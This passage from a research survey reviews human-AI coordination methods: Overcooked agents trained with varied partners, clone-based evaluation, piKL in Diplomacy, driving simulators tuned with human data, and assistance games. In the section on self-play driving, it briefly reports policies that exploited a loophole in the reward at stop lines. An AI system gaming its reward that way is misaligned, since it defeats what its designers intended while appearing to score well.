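Jha and colleagues' first attempt to combine varied kitchens with varied partners went badly. When they made the partner act partly at random during cross-environment training, the simulated score in the original kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They suspected that such varied training needed larger networks and more time.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) successfully combines varied partners with varied environments. Its method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), has two stages. First, several agents train separately by self-play, each across many generated kitchens. Then a new agent trains in generated kitchens with frozen early, middle and late versions of six of these agents, maximising the average of $V_m(\pi,\rho)$ over both kitchens and partners.

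The new agent also has to predict what the game will look like one step later. It knows its own action but not its partner's, so an accurate prediction requires anticipating what the partner will do. Without this task, the agent scored clearly lower with unfamiliar artificial partners.

In the trial, 73 people each played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in either the Coordination Ring or the Counter Circuit kitchen. The agents came from CECP, Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi, Jha and colleagues' method, and PACE, which rewards an agent for working out which partner it has. The CECP agent scored significantly higher than each of the other five. People also rated it the best at adapting to them, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. Neither the CECP agent nor Jha and colleagues' agent had trained in either kitchen, while the other four had.

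CECP's partners were about as varied as Fictitious Co-Play's and much less varied than CoMeDi's. On the researchers' own measure of how differently a population's members act in the same situation, CECP's population averaged 0.30 across the original kitchens, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.43 for CoMeDi. Greater differences between partners are therefore not enough on their own to make a better teammate, and what the agent learns from them may matter more. CECP's internal state contained information about whether an artificial partner was a beginner or an expert, and the agent used it. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but with a beginner it walked to another pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would cook.

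None of the six agents learned from human data. The trial is therefore strong evidence that an agent can cooperate with people without such data, but it cannot show whether the data would have improved CECP.

### Steering artificial partners towards people

Human recordings are scarce, while artificial ones are cheap. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, combined them in a method called GAMMA. It treats a player's style as a list of 16 numbers, $z$:

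1. Train a population of artificial agents, using MEP in the main version, and record 100,000 games between them.
2. Train one network to summarise a recorded game as a value of $z$, and another to predict a player's next action from $z$ and what has happened so far. Together they form a generative model, which can produce players that were not in the recordings.
3. Adjust the second network using a small set of human games.
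4. Summarise the human games and find their average style, $\bar z$.
5. For each practice game, draw a style at random from a normal distribution centred on $\bar z$, let the model play as that partner, and train the agent by reinforcement learning.

The partners in step 5 tend to resemble people, but some have styles that no one in the small human dataset showed. The researchers also trained a version without steps 3 and 4, which draws from the whole range of artificial styles and uses no human data.

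They tested nine agents with 80 people in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a harder variant called Multi-strategy Counter. In the harder kitchen, cooks can make onion or tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient may ruin the dish. They had 38 human games of about 400 steps for this kitchen. The table gives the average score for five of the agents.

| Practice partners | Human data | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
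|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| MEP pool | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Clone of people | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Partners generated from MEP | No | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Generated partners steered towards people | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The steered version scored highest in both kitchens. It scored significantly higher than the MEP pool in both, but in the harder kitchen it was not significantly better than the agent trained with a simple clone (p = 0.43).

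The last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of human data, which added 10 points in Counter Circuit and 4.8 in Multi-strategy Counter. Liang and colleagues do not report a test of these differences, but their standard errors allow a rough one. The gain is about 2.8 times its standard error in Counter Circuit and about 1.2 times in Multi-strategy Counter. Human data therefore probably helped in Counter Circuit, but the gain in Multi-strategy Counter could easily be chance.

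The clone beat Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues had found. Liang and colleagues trained their clone on more human games than Strouse and colleagues had, and used eight agents in the Fictitious Co-Play pool instead of 32. The smaller pool is unlikely to explain the whole reversal, because when Strouse and colleagues cut the pool from 32 agents to eight in tests with a proxy, the average fell only from 10.6 deliveries to 9.1.

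A generative model also depends on the games it learns from. CoMeDi's population never learned to use tomatoes, so the partners generated from it didn't use them either. An agent trained with these partners scored 34.7 in the harder kitchen, not much more than the 27.1 scored by an agent trained directly with CoMeDi's population.

### Learning from the last few games

People who work together regularly can learn each other's habits. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, built an agent that uses its recent games with a partner to decide how to act:

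1. Train pairs of artificial agents. One has a hidden preference, such as staying still or avoiding dishes, and the other learns the best response to it.
2. Record games from 36 varied pairs.
3. Show a transformer, the type of network behind language models, several games with one partner and a separate situation. Train it to predict what the best-responding agent would do there.
4. With a new partner, start with an empty record and add each game as it ends, keeping the most recent five.

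The network is fixed after training, and only the record of games changes. Keeping more than five games worsened performance, probably because old games no longer reflected how the pair was playing.

In the trial, 36 people played eight games in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring. The table shows the results next to the agents' scores with unfamiliar artificial partners in the same kitchen. The "clone" here imitates the artificial agents from step 1, not people, so none of the four agents used human data.

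| Agent | Score with artificial partners | Score with people | Rating for collaboration | Rating for adapting | People who chose it as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Clone of artificial agents | 26.2 | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

Half of the participants preferred CooT, whereas random choices would have given it nine votes. This preference is clearer than the difference in score, because the margins of error for CooT (63.5 ± 9.5) and MEP (53.0 ± 5.1) overlap. CooT's lead over MEP for adapting was also small, although CooT was designed to adapt. Eight games may have been too few to show its full benefit, since it kept improving for about 15 games with artificial partners.

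### Can a clone predict how people will play?

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often test agents with a human proxy. For example, *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) used clones of human players to test an agent that learns reusable skills for different kinds of partner.

Tests with a clone often give the same broad ranking of agents as tests with real people. In the 2019 study, the agent trained with a clone did better than the self-play agents when paired with either the test clone or real people, though its lead was smaller with people. Fictitious Co-Play came first with both kinds of partner in Strouse and colleagues' study, as did CECP in its own study.

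Clones are less reliable for comparing good agents. Liang and colleagues warn that an agent trained with one clone can learn to exploit weaknesses that another clone shares. When they tested their steered agent with a clone built from separate recordings, it did no better than the agent trained with a clone. With people in Counter Circuit, the steered agent scored 91.1 and the clone-trained agent 53.5, a very large difference that did not show up in the clone test.

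Tests with artificial partners that do not imitate people can be even more misleading. In the CooT study, HSP had the highest average with artificial partners and the lowest with people.

These failures occur partly because a clone plays the same way from the first game to the last. People learn the agent's habits and work around them, which can compensate for an agent that doesn't adapt. They also get better at the game. In Liang and colleagues' trial, about half the participants described themselves as Overcooked novices, and scores rose as people played more games. Clones also usually learn from games between two people, but people divide the work differently when their partner is an agent.

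A clone test is therefore useful for rejecting agents that cannot cooperate at all, but a small lead in such a test is weak evidence that an agent would do better with people.

### Scores and ratings

A team can score well because the person does most of the work or has learned to keep out of the agent's way, so researchers also ask participants what they thought of their partners.

People sometimes prefer an agent that doesn't help them score higher. In Strouse and colleagues' trial, people delivered about as many soups with the agent trained with a clone of human players as with the agent from an ordinary population, but they clearly preferred the agent trained with the clone (p = 0.003). Their preference for Fictitious Co-Play over the clone-trained agent was only just significant (p = 0.047), despite Fictitious Co-Play's large lead in deliveries. Training with a clone that imitated people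 may have taught the agent to behave in ways people liked, even though it delivered fewer soups than Fictitious Co-Play.

Jha and colleagues found the sharpest disagreement between scores and people's ratings. E3T scored higher than the cross-environment agent, but people rated the cross-environment agent higher on average over seven questions. They rated a version of it with some extra training in the test kitchen significantly higher than E3T (p < 0.01). The cross-environment agent also collided with people least. Giving way to someone who has chosen a poor route can lower the team's score, so the behaviour people liked may partly explain the agent's lower score.

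In the CooT trial, the clone scored 10.5 points more than HSP but got lower ratings. In other trials, scores and ratings mostly agree. CECP led on both, and in Liang and colleagues' trial the agents with higher scores usually had higher ratings. When the two disagree, neither can replace the other, since a person might reasonably accept a slightly slower kitchen robot if it doesn't get in their way.

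### The value of a little human data

The best argument for human data is that the steered partners got the highest scores in their trial using a few dozen recorded games. Their gain over similar partners without human data was probably real in one of the two kitchens. The recordings also need not cost much. At the 17 to 33 cents per game that McDonald and Gonzalez paid online, the 38 games for Multi-strategy Counter would cost less than $13. Fictitious Co-Play, by contrast, must train 32 agents before it starts training the one that people will use. Saving money is a weak reason to avoid human data in a simple online game, though collecting it with physical robots would be far more expensive.

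The case against needing human data rests on how well agents perform in new kitchens. A clone needs human recordings from every kitchen where its partner will train, whereas a generator can produce new kitchens indefinitely. CECP had never seen the test kitchens or any human play, yet it outperformed methods that had trained in those kitchens. If an agent has to work in thousands of different homes, the ability to handle new kitchens is a bigger advantage than ten points in one familiar kitchen.

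The trials show that, in games of this kind, an agent can cooperate well with people it has never met without learning from human data. It is still unclear whether human data would improve the best current agents, because the trials of CECP and CooT did not include an agent trained with human clones or with steered partners. A designer could also combine the methods by steering CECP's partners towards human styles, or by adding recordings of people to the games that CooT learns from.

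### Beyond a few small kitchens

Nearly all of this evidence comes from two-player Overcooked, and the four most recent trials used only three kitchens in total, all with players walking round a central counter. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) provides some support from a different, generated task. Its agents learned to use natural connections between actions and what they refer to, as when a person holds up three fingers to ask for three objects, and they coordinated with people without any human data.

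In the standard kitchens, both players can see everything, so an agent can often cope by watching its partner and getting out of the way. Conventions matter more when players have to communicate through their actions, as in OvercookedV2. If people already share a convention for what a gesture means, artificial agents won't necessarily arrive at the same one on their own, so even a few recordings of people could be valuable. The trials with people described here did not test this.

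The participants were online workers or volunteers who usually spent a minute or less on each game. Their opinion of an agent might change if they played with it for a month. They might grow tired of an accommodating agent, or stop minding a stubborn one once they had learned its habits.

All of these agents also trained with a known reward for serving soup. Strouse and colleagues point out that their method requires such a reward and will produce poor partners if it doesn't match how people approach the task. Training with artificial partners can teach a robot to share a kitchen with someone who wants soup, but the robot still has to learn from that person whether they want it.

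## How is imitation of people combined with self-play?

Recordings of people can shape the agent itself as well as its practice partners. But an agent that only imitates people copies their mistakes and may miss the planning behind their best moves. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a chess program that learned to predict the moves of players rated 1900 to 1999 but plays clearly worse than they do, except in very fast games.

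Programs that learned chess and Go through self-play are better than any human, but they often play in ways that people find hard to follow. This doesn't matter when the aim is to win a two-player zero-sum game, because an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, but it is a problem when players need to cooperate. In Overcooked, for example, self-play agents kept colliding with people.

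### Choosing the group's convention

A few demonstrations can be enough to steer self-play towards a particular convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, simulated ten cars on a grid. A car earned 1 point for each goal it reached and lost 5 for hitting another car. Over 20 separate training runs, the cars learned to keep left in some runs and right in others. A car trained under one convention did badly among cars trained under the other.

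Their method adds a term to the usual objective of self-play. If $\mathcal{D}_i$ is a small set of observed states and actions for agent $i$, the agent maximises

$$V_i(\pi) + \lambda \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}_i} \ln \pi_i(a \mid s).$$

The second term rewards the agent for giving a high probability to the observed actions. Twenty observations, two from each car, were enough for a new car to learn which side the others drove on. A car trained only to imitate the same 20 observations drove badly. The new car needed the observations only to learn whether to drive on the left or the right, because it learned everything else about driving through self-play.

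The method also worked when there were far more conventions. In the speaker-and-listener task, a speaker with 20 symbols can name three landmarks in $20 \times 19 \times 18 = 6{,}840$ ways, so agents trained separately could not understand each other. A new agent learned the existing code from a fairly small number of observations. Cloning was enough for the speaker, which only has to match three landmarks to three symbols, but it failed for the listener, which also has to find its way to the landmark.

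Demonstrations can lead to a better equilibrium than self-play finds alone. In a stag hunt on a grid, two agents each earned 5 points for reaching the stag together and 1 point for a plant. Self-play never produced agents that hunted the stag, because hunting earns nothing until the partner has also learned to hunt. When Lerer and Peysakhovich added observations of agents that did hunt the stag, the new agent often learned to hunt with those agents.

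The method assumes that the group is already at an equilibrium, and it was tested on groups of programs. The extra term can also create equilibria that the original game doesn't have. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If the data force one agent to choose A, the other four can settle on B, and none of the four gains by switching. Reducing $\lambda$ to zero during training removes this risk, although a constant $\lambda$ caused no visible problems in the experiments.

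### Weighing human habits against value

Lerer and Peysakhovich use their observations only in training. Jacob and colleagues instead bring in a model of human play when the agent plans each move. Their method, piKL, looks for a policy that earns a high return without straying far from what people do. Let $h(a)$ be the probability that the human model gives to action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the action's estimated value. The agent maximises

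$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{h(a)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the agent plays exactly like the human model and grows as the two differ. The probabilities must add up to one, so the solution includes a constant $\mu$ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(a)$ to zero gives

$$Q(a) - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{h(a)} - \lambda - \mu = 0.$$

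Since $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the same for every action, the probability of an action is proportional to its human probability times an exponential of its value:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{h(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b h(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}.$$

Suppose people choose a familiar action 90 per cent of the time and a rarer one 10 per cent of the time, but the rarer one is worth 1 point more.

| | Familiar action | Rarer action |
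|---|---|---|
| Human probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value | 0 | 1 |
| Weight with $\lambda = 1$ | $0.9 \times e^0 = 0.9$ | $0.1 \times e^1 \approx 0.27$ |
| Probability with $\lambda = 1$ | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Weight with $\lambda = 0.2$ | $0.9 \times e^0 = 0.9$ | $0.1 \times e^5 \approx 14.8$ |
| Probability with $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The agent plays almost like the human model when $\lambda$ is large and almost always takes the most valuable action when $\lambda$ is small. The exception is when the human model gives the most valuable action zero probability, in which case the agent never takes that action. If the human model gives all actions equal probability, the rule reduces to the formula for noisy choice that researchers use to infer rewards in the stag hunt.

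### Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues tested piKL in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and a player who never cooperates has little chance of winning. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

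The value of an order depends on what the other six players do. On each turn, the agent therefore works out everyone's policy together:

1. A network trained to imitate people proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player. An action is a full set of orders for that player's units.
2. The program draws an action for every player from that player's current policy.
3. A second network, also trained on human games, estimates how well each player's alternatives would have done against the actions that the others took.
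4. The program updates the average value of each action and recalculates the policies with the piKL rule, adding a little extra randomness in early rounds.
5. After many rounds of steps 2 to 4, the agent draws its real action from its average policy.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weaker penalty for departing from human play, $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored about 5 per cent more than the same search without the penalty and was about 6 per cent better at predicting human orders. A different search method gave a similar result in chess. Adding search to the clone raised its accuracy in predicting the moves of players rated 1900 from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent, and the version with search won most of its games against the clone.

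*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added self-play training and changed the planning in two ways. First, the program draws each player's $\lambda$ from a range of values, because people vary in how closely they follow typical human play. Second, the agent chooses its own orders with a low $\lambda$, so it plays closer to the best response while modelling the others as people of varying skill.

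Two versions of this agent, Diplodocus, played in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people, and nobody knew which player was the agent. Seven equally good players would each average a score of 14.3 per cent. The ranks cover the 43 participants who played at least five games, and correct for the strength of the opposition and the starting position.

| Agent | Use of human data | Average score | Rank |
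|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Human penalty throughout self-play | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a wider range of $\lambda$ | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained to respond to clones of people | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best human players. BRBot learned in much the same way as Carroll and colleagues' clone-trained agent in Overcooked. It is much clearer that Diplodocus is better than DORA. DORA's method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of the game, so DORA probably did poorly here because it had to cooperate with people.

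Without the penalty, an agent that started self-play from a human clone still became less human-like, and its predictions of human moves got worse as training went on. Its average score in a pool of other programs was 15 per cent, compared with 28 and 29 per cent for the two versions of Diplodocus.

Later in 2022, Meta built Cicero for the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in writing. Cicero combined planning based on piKL with a language model that wrote its messages. In an online league, it ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

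### Ranking simulated traffic without new labels

Researchers have since applied similar methods to road traffic. Developers test automated cars in simulators, where the surrounding drivers should behave like people. If a simulator replays recorded traffic, the other drivers won't brake when the test car pulls out. Most simulators therefore use clones of human drivers. The clones divide each vehicle's movement into short pieces and predict the next piece, much as a language model predicts the next word. Small prediction errors build up, and the clones leave the road or collide.

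The studies below use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains nine-second scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. A public benchmark scores simulators for realism. The simulator receives one second of a scene and generates 32 eight-second continuations. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how probable the real outcome was among those continuations, based on features such as speed, distance to other vehicles and position on the road. Details of the scoring have changed, so scores from different studies are not directly comparable.

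People could improve the clones by ranking simulated scenes, but this is slow. Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, asked five people to rank 500 pairs. A pair took 0.7 seconds on average when the scenes had one agent, and 42 seconds when they had 80. They estimated that ranking all the data for their experiments would take one person 633 days. Their method takes the rankings from the existing recordings instead:

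1. For each recorded scene, the clone generates 64 continuations.
2. The program describes every vehicle and pedestrian at every moment by five features: whether it has collided, its distance from the road's edge, its clearance from others, how hard it is steering or accelerating, and its speed.
3. For each agent, the program pairs moments in the continuation with moments in the recording so that the total difference in features is as small as possible. Collisions count most in this difference. Adding up the agents' totals gives the continuation's distance from the recording.
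4. The 16 nearest continuations count as preferred and the 16 farthest as not preferred, which gives 16 comparisons.
5. The program adjusts the clone to make the preferred continuations more likely relative to the others.

Step 5 needs no separate reward model, because the policy itself implies a value for each action. Rearranging the piKL rule gives $Q(a) = \lambda \ln\big(\pi(a)/h(a)\big)$ plus a constant, so an action's implied value is higher when the policy $\pi$ takes it more often than the original clone $h$ did. The method puts these values into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the policy until the values fit the rankings.

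Realism rose from 0.721 to 0.739, mostly because vehicles kept to the road better. Treating the recording as the only good example and all the clone's continuations as bad left realism at 0.720, so the differences between those continuations were useful for training.

The distance from a recording is only a rough guide to what people would prefer. Tian and Goel acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't always mean better behaviour, and that the result depends heavily on the features. When they used only the comfort feature, realism fell to 0.705, below the original clone. Three further problems follow from the design:

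- The recording shows one acceptable outcome. If the real driver went first at a junction, a simulated driver who politely waits may rank lower, even though people would accept either.
- The pairing ignores the order of events. Braking and then accelerating can look the same as accelerating and then braking.
- Anything outside the five features, such as failing to signal, has no effect on the ranking.

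Tian and Goel could have used their timing study to measure how often the automatic rankings agree with human ones, but they report only how long the participants took.

### Using realism as a reward

A more direct approach is to train the simulator on the realism score itself. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, did this by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original clone. The difficulty is that the score applies to a whole set of continuations and doesn't show which ones helped. They therefore calculate how the score changes when they leave each one out. If $S_{-i}$ is the score without continuation $i$, its reward is

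$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_{-j} - S_{-i}.$$

Suppose there are four continuations, and the score is 0.76 without the first, 0.78 without the second, 0.78 without the third, and 0.80 without the fourth. The average of these scores is 0.78, so the first continuation gets a reward of 0.02, the second and third get zero, and the fourth gets −0.02.

The realism score on the benchmark's test scenes rose from 0.7824 to 0.7867, slightly above the 0.7856 of the best other method that started from the same kind of simulator. The gain is small, and training a model on a score tends to raise that score. Ahmadi and colleagues call the score a proxy and suggest that flaws in it may partly explain why it has recently levelled off. Rewarding the model only for avoiding collisions and staying on the road lowered realism on validation scenes, so safe driving and realistic driving are evidently different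 goals.

### Scoring actions as the simulation runs

Clones behave oddly partly because the recordings come from a single car's sensors. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who brakes for an obstacle that the recording car cannot see. From this, the clone learns to stop for no apparent reason.

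Their method, CRAFT, leaves the clone unchanged and adds a second network that checks its proposals. To train this network, they let the clone continue recorded scenes and used rules to label collisions, traffic violations and physically implausible movements. The network learned from individual labels and from comparisons between continuations of the same scene. While the simulation runs, it gives each candidate action a score $R(a)$, and the program chooses actions with probability proportional to

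$$h(a)\,e^{\beta R(a)}.$$

This is the piKL rule with $\beta = 1/\lambda$ and a learned score in place of the action's value. The share of scenes with a collision fell from 15.7 to 10.8 per cent, and the share with a traffic violation from 36.5 to 26.6 per cent. Realism also fell, from 0.7647 to 0.7189.

Wang and colleagues argue that the realism score is higher for behaviour close to the recordings, even when that behaviour makes no sense in the full scene. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the whole drop in the score. On separate measures, the vehicles' speeds became more like those in the recordings, while the distances between them became less so. The study shows that traffic became safer and more law-abiding, but it can't show whether the driving became more humanlike, because the labels came from rules and no person judged the results.

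### Self-play with half an hour of human driving

The methods above start with a clone and correct it. Another option is to start with self-play and add a small amount of human data, as the Diplomacy researchers did. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained a clone on 30 minutes of driving. They then trained a new policy by self-play, with a reward only for reaching a destination and a penalty of

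$$\lambda \sum_a h(a) \ln \frac{h(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

This penalty is large when the policy gives a low probability to something people often do, whereas piKL's penalty is large when the policy often does something people rarely do. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty mattered little in their games.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky report collisions in 3 per cent of cases when agents drive among copies of themselves in the 200 scenes they trained on. The following results are for 10,000 new scenes, where the policy controls one vehicle and the rest replay human recordings.

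| Policy | Reached destination | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Self-play | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

The penalty roughly halved the collision rate of self-play, to the clone's level, and the policy reached its destination far more often than the clone did. Its collision rate of nearly 15 per cent was still very high. The slow simulator limited training to 140 million steps.

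Two years later, a faster simulator could run 20 billion steps, about 60 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used it to measure how much human driving data the method needs in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They also added a penalty for collisions and for leaving the road. The table again shows results among replayed human drivers, and includes only collisions that the policy caused.

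| Policy | Human driving used | Collisions at fault | Left the road | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with human penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.725 |
| Large-scale imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.755 |

With three hours of driving data, at-fault collisions fell slightly further, to 0.6 per cent, and more data brought no clear gain. Imitation still gave the most realistic driving. However, the policy trained with the human penalty left the road more often than the one trained by plain self-play.

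The policy trained by plain self-play finished in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the policy trained with the penalty, and squeezed through narrow gaps where the other policy waited. Its crashes were also worse. In 23.3 per cent of them, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0 per cent with the penalty.

Replayed drivers cannot react, so some of these collisions would not happen with real people, who might brake. Real people might also respond to an odd manoeuvre in ways the recordings don't show. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent.

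### Driving without human data

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) is the main evidence that driving policies don't need human recordings. Its system, GIGAFLOW, trained one policy for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists by self-play on a very large scale. Cornelisse and colleagues accept that the resulting driving was cautious and natural, but object that the designers had to tune nine reward terms individually and randomly vary the simulated conditions. Much of what people know about driving was therefore built into the reward.

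Later attempts show how much depends on those details. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies built on GIGAFLOW's ideas and trained on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where the researchers hope to use them on real roads. The policies turned from the correct lane and got through junctions without collisions in tests designed for those skills, but they did worse than GIGAFLOW on two standard benchmarks. They ignored stop signs, exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate.

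Whether to use human data or change the reward depends largely on whether designers can write down what other road users expect. Rules about lanes and red lights are explicit, and a simulator can check them. How large a gap to leave, or when to let someone in, is much harder to specify, but half an hour of ordinary driving contains many examples. Human data should also reduce agents' tendency to rely too much on others to cooperate, because agents that practise only with copies of themselves can count on perfectly accommodating partners. Ignoring stop signs is easier to fix in the reward, since a short recording may contain few stop signs.

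The purpose of the policy also matters. A simulator needs both impatient and careful drivers, which designers can produce by varying the weights in a hand-written reward, as the Tartu researchers did. Cloning typical driving pushes every agent towards the same average style. This is useful for a car that has to fit in with local traffic, though a town with different habits may need its own recordings.

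No direct comparison shows which approach produces better driving. Cornelisse and colleagues improved on a self-play policy that was rewarded only for arriving safely. Their results show that 30 minutes of human driving data helps a great deal when added to that simple reward, but not how much it would help when added to GIGAFLOW's nine reward terms. A designer could also combine the approaches, using reward terms for the written rules and a penalty based on human driving for the unwritten ones.

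## What changes when the person is a partner in the task as well as a teacher?

A person cooking with a robot that she knows is learning from her may act differently than she would alone. She might work in an unusual order, hold up an ingredient, or undo something the robot has just done. A program that treats these actions as an expert's ordinary work will misinterpret them. In an assistance game, teaching is part of the task, because the person does better when the robot learns what she wants.

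### One reward that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game by listing its parts:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

The states $S$, the human's and the robot's actions $A^H$ and $A^R$, the probabilities $T$ of each next state and the discount factor $\gamma$ work as in any Markov game. $\Theta$ is the set of possible goals, and for a goal $\theta$ both players receive the reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. $P_0$ gives the probability of each starting state and goal. Both players know $P_0$, but only the person sees $\theta$. The definition doesn't require the person to teach or the robot to learn, but the shared reward gives both a reason to.

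Games in which both players have private information are extremely hard to solve in general. In an assistance game, the goal is the only private information, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can turn the game into a problem for one imaginary coordinator, who sees everything except the goal. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the person a rule, such as "fetch an onion if you want soup and a tomato if you want salad". The person's action is then evidence about the goal.

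This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent acting with hidden information. Each hidden state is a pair of a world state and a goal, so a kitchen with 1,000 states and 20 possible dishes has 20,000 hidden states. To play optimally, the robot needs only the current state and its belief, meaning the probability it gives to each goal, rather than the whole history.

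POMDPs are still hard to solve, and the coordinator's solution assumes that the two players agreed on their rules beforehand. A person and a robot that have never met have no agreed conventions, like two strangers playing Coordination Ring.

### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

Suppose a person needs paperclips and staples. She values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

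If $\theta = 0.49$, staples are worth slightly more, so an expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 more, but she would be better off if it made 50 of each.

| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

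She gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later by making one of each. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth $92(1-\theta)$, while the balanced choice is worth 51 whatever $\theta$ is. She should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). An expert acting alone would do so only if $\theta$ were exactly one half.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. An expert went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A demonstrator who planned for the robot's inference also visited other valuable areas, and the robot did better afterwards, even though it used the same form of inverse reinforcement learning in both cases. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderately noisy demonstrator. If it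 expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection, too many goals fit the same path.

### A robot that expects to be taught

The robot in these examples still assumes that the person is ignoring it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that this assumption can leave the person unable to correct the robot. In the paper's example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each place one more. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

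Suppose the person wants the wide shape and places a block at the side. An expert working alone would always do this for the wide shape, and half the time for the tall one. If the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is $b$, it rises to

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

This is below one half whenever $b$ is below one third. A robot that starts at $b = 0.2$ moves only to 0.33, places its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person places her block on top instead, the robot puts the last one at the side and still completes the tall shape, so she cannot get the shape she wants whatever she does.

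A robot that expects to be taught also considers what the person could have done instead. If she had wanted the tall shape, she could have placed her block on top, which would have left no doubt. Since she placed it on the side, the robot concludes that she wants the wide shape. In the limiting case of a perfectly rational person, the robot becomes certain after one action, whatever it believed before.

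The signal doesn't reduce the reward here, because starting with the top block is just as good a way to build the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives optimal play for the rest of the game if every goal has its own distinctive action and taking that action loses no value. The calculation is then about as easy as planning with a known goal. The office example doesn't meet these conditions, because the person has to give up a little reward to make herself clear.

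Critics worry that such a robot will go wrong if the person isn't trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the robot responds more strongly to what people do, which gives them more control. This is only partly reassuring, because if someone who wants the tall shape places the side block first without thinking, the robot builds the wide shape. The simpler robot with $b = 0.2$ would have built the tall one. The analysis covers only calculated behaviour, so how often people would make this slip is unknown.

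### Actions as evidence instead of ratings

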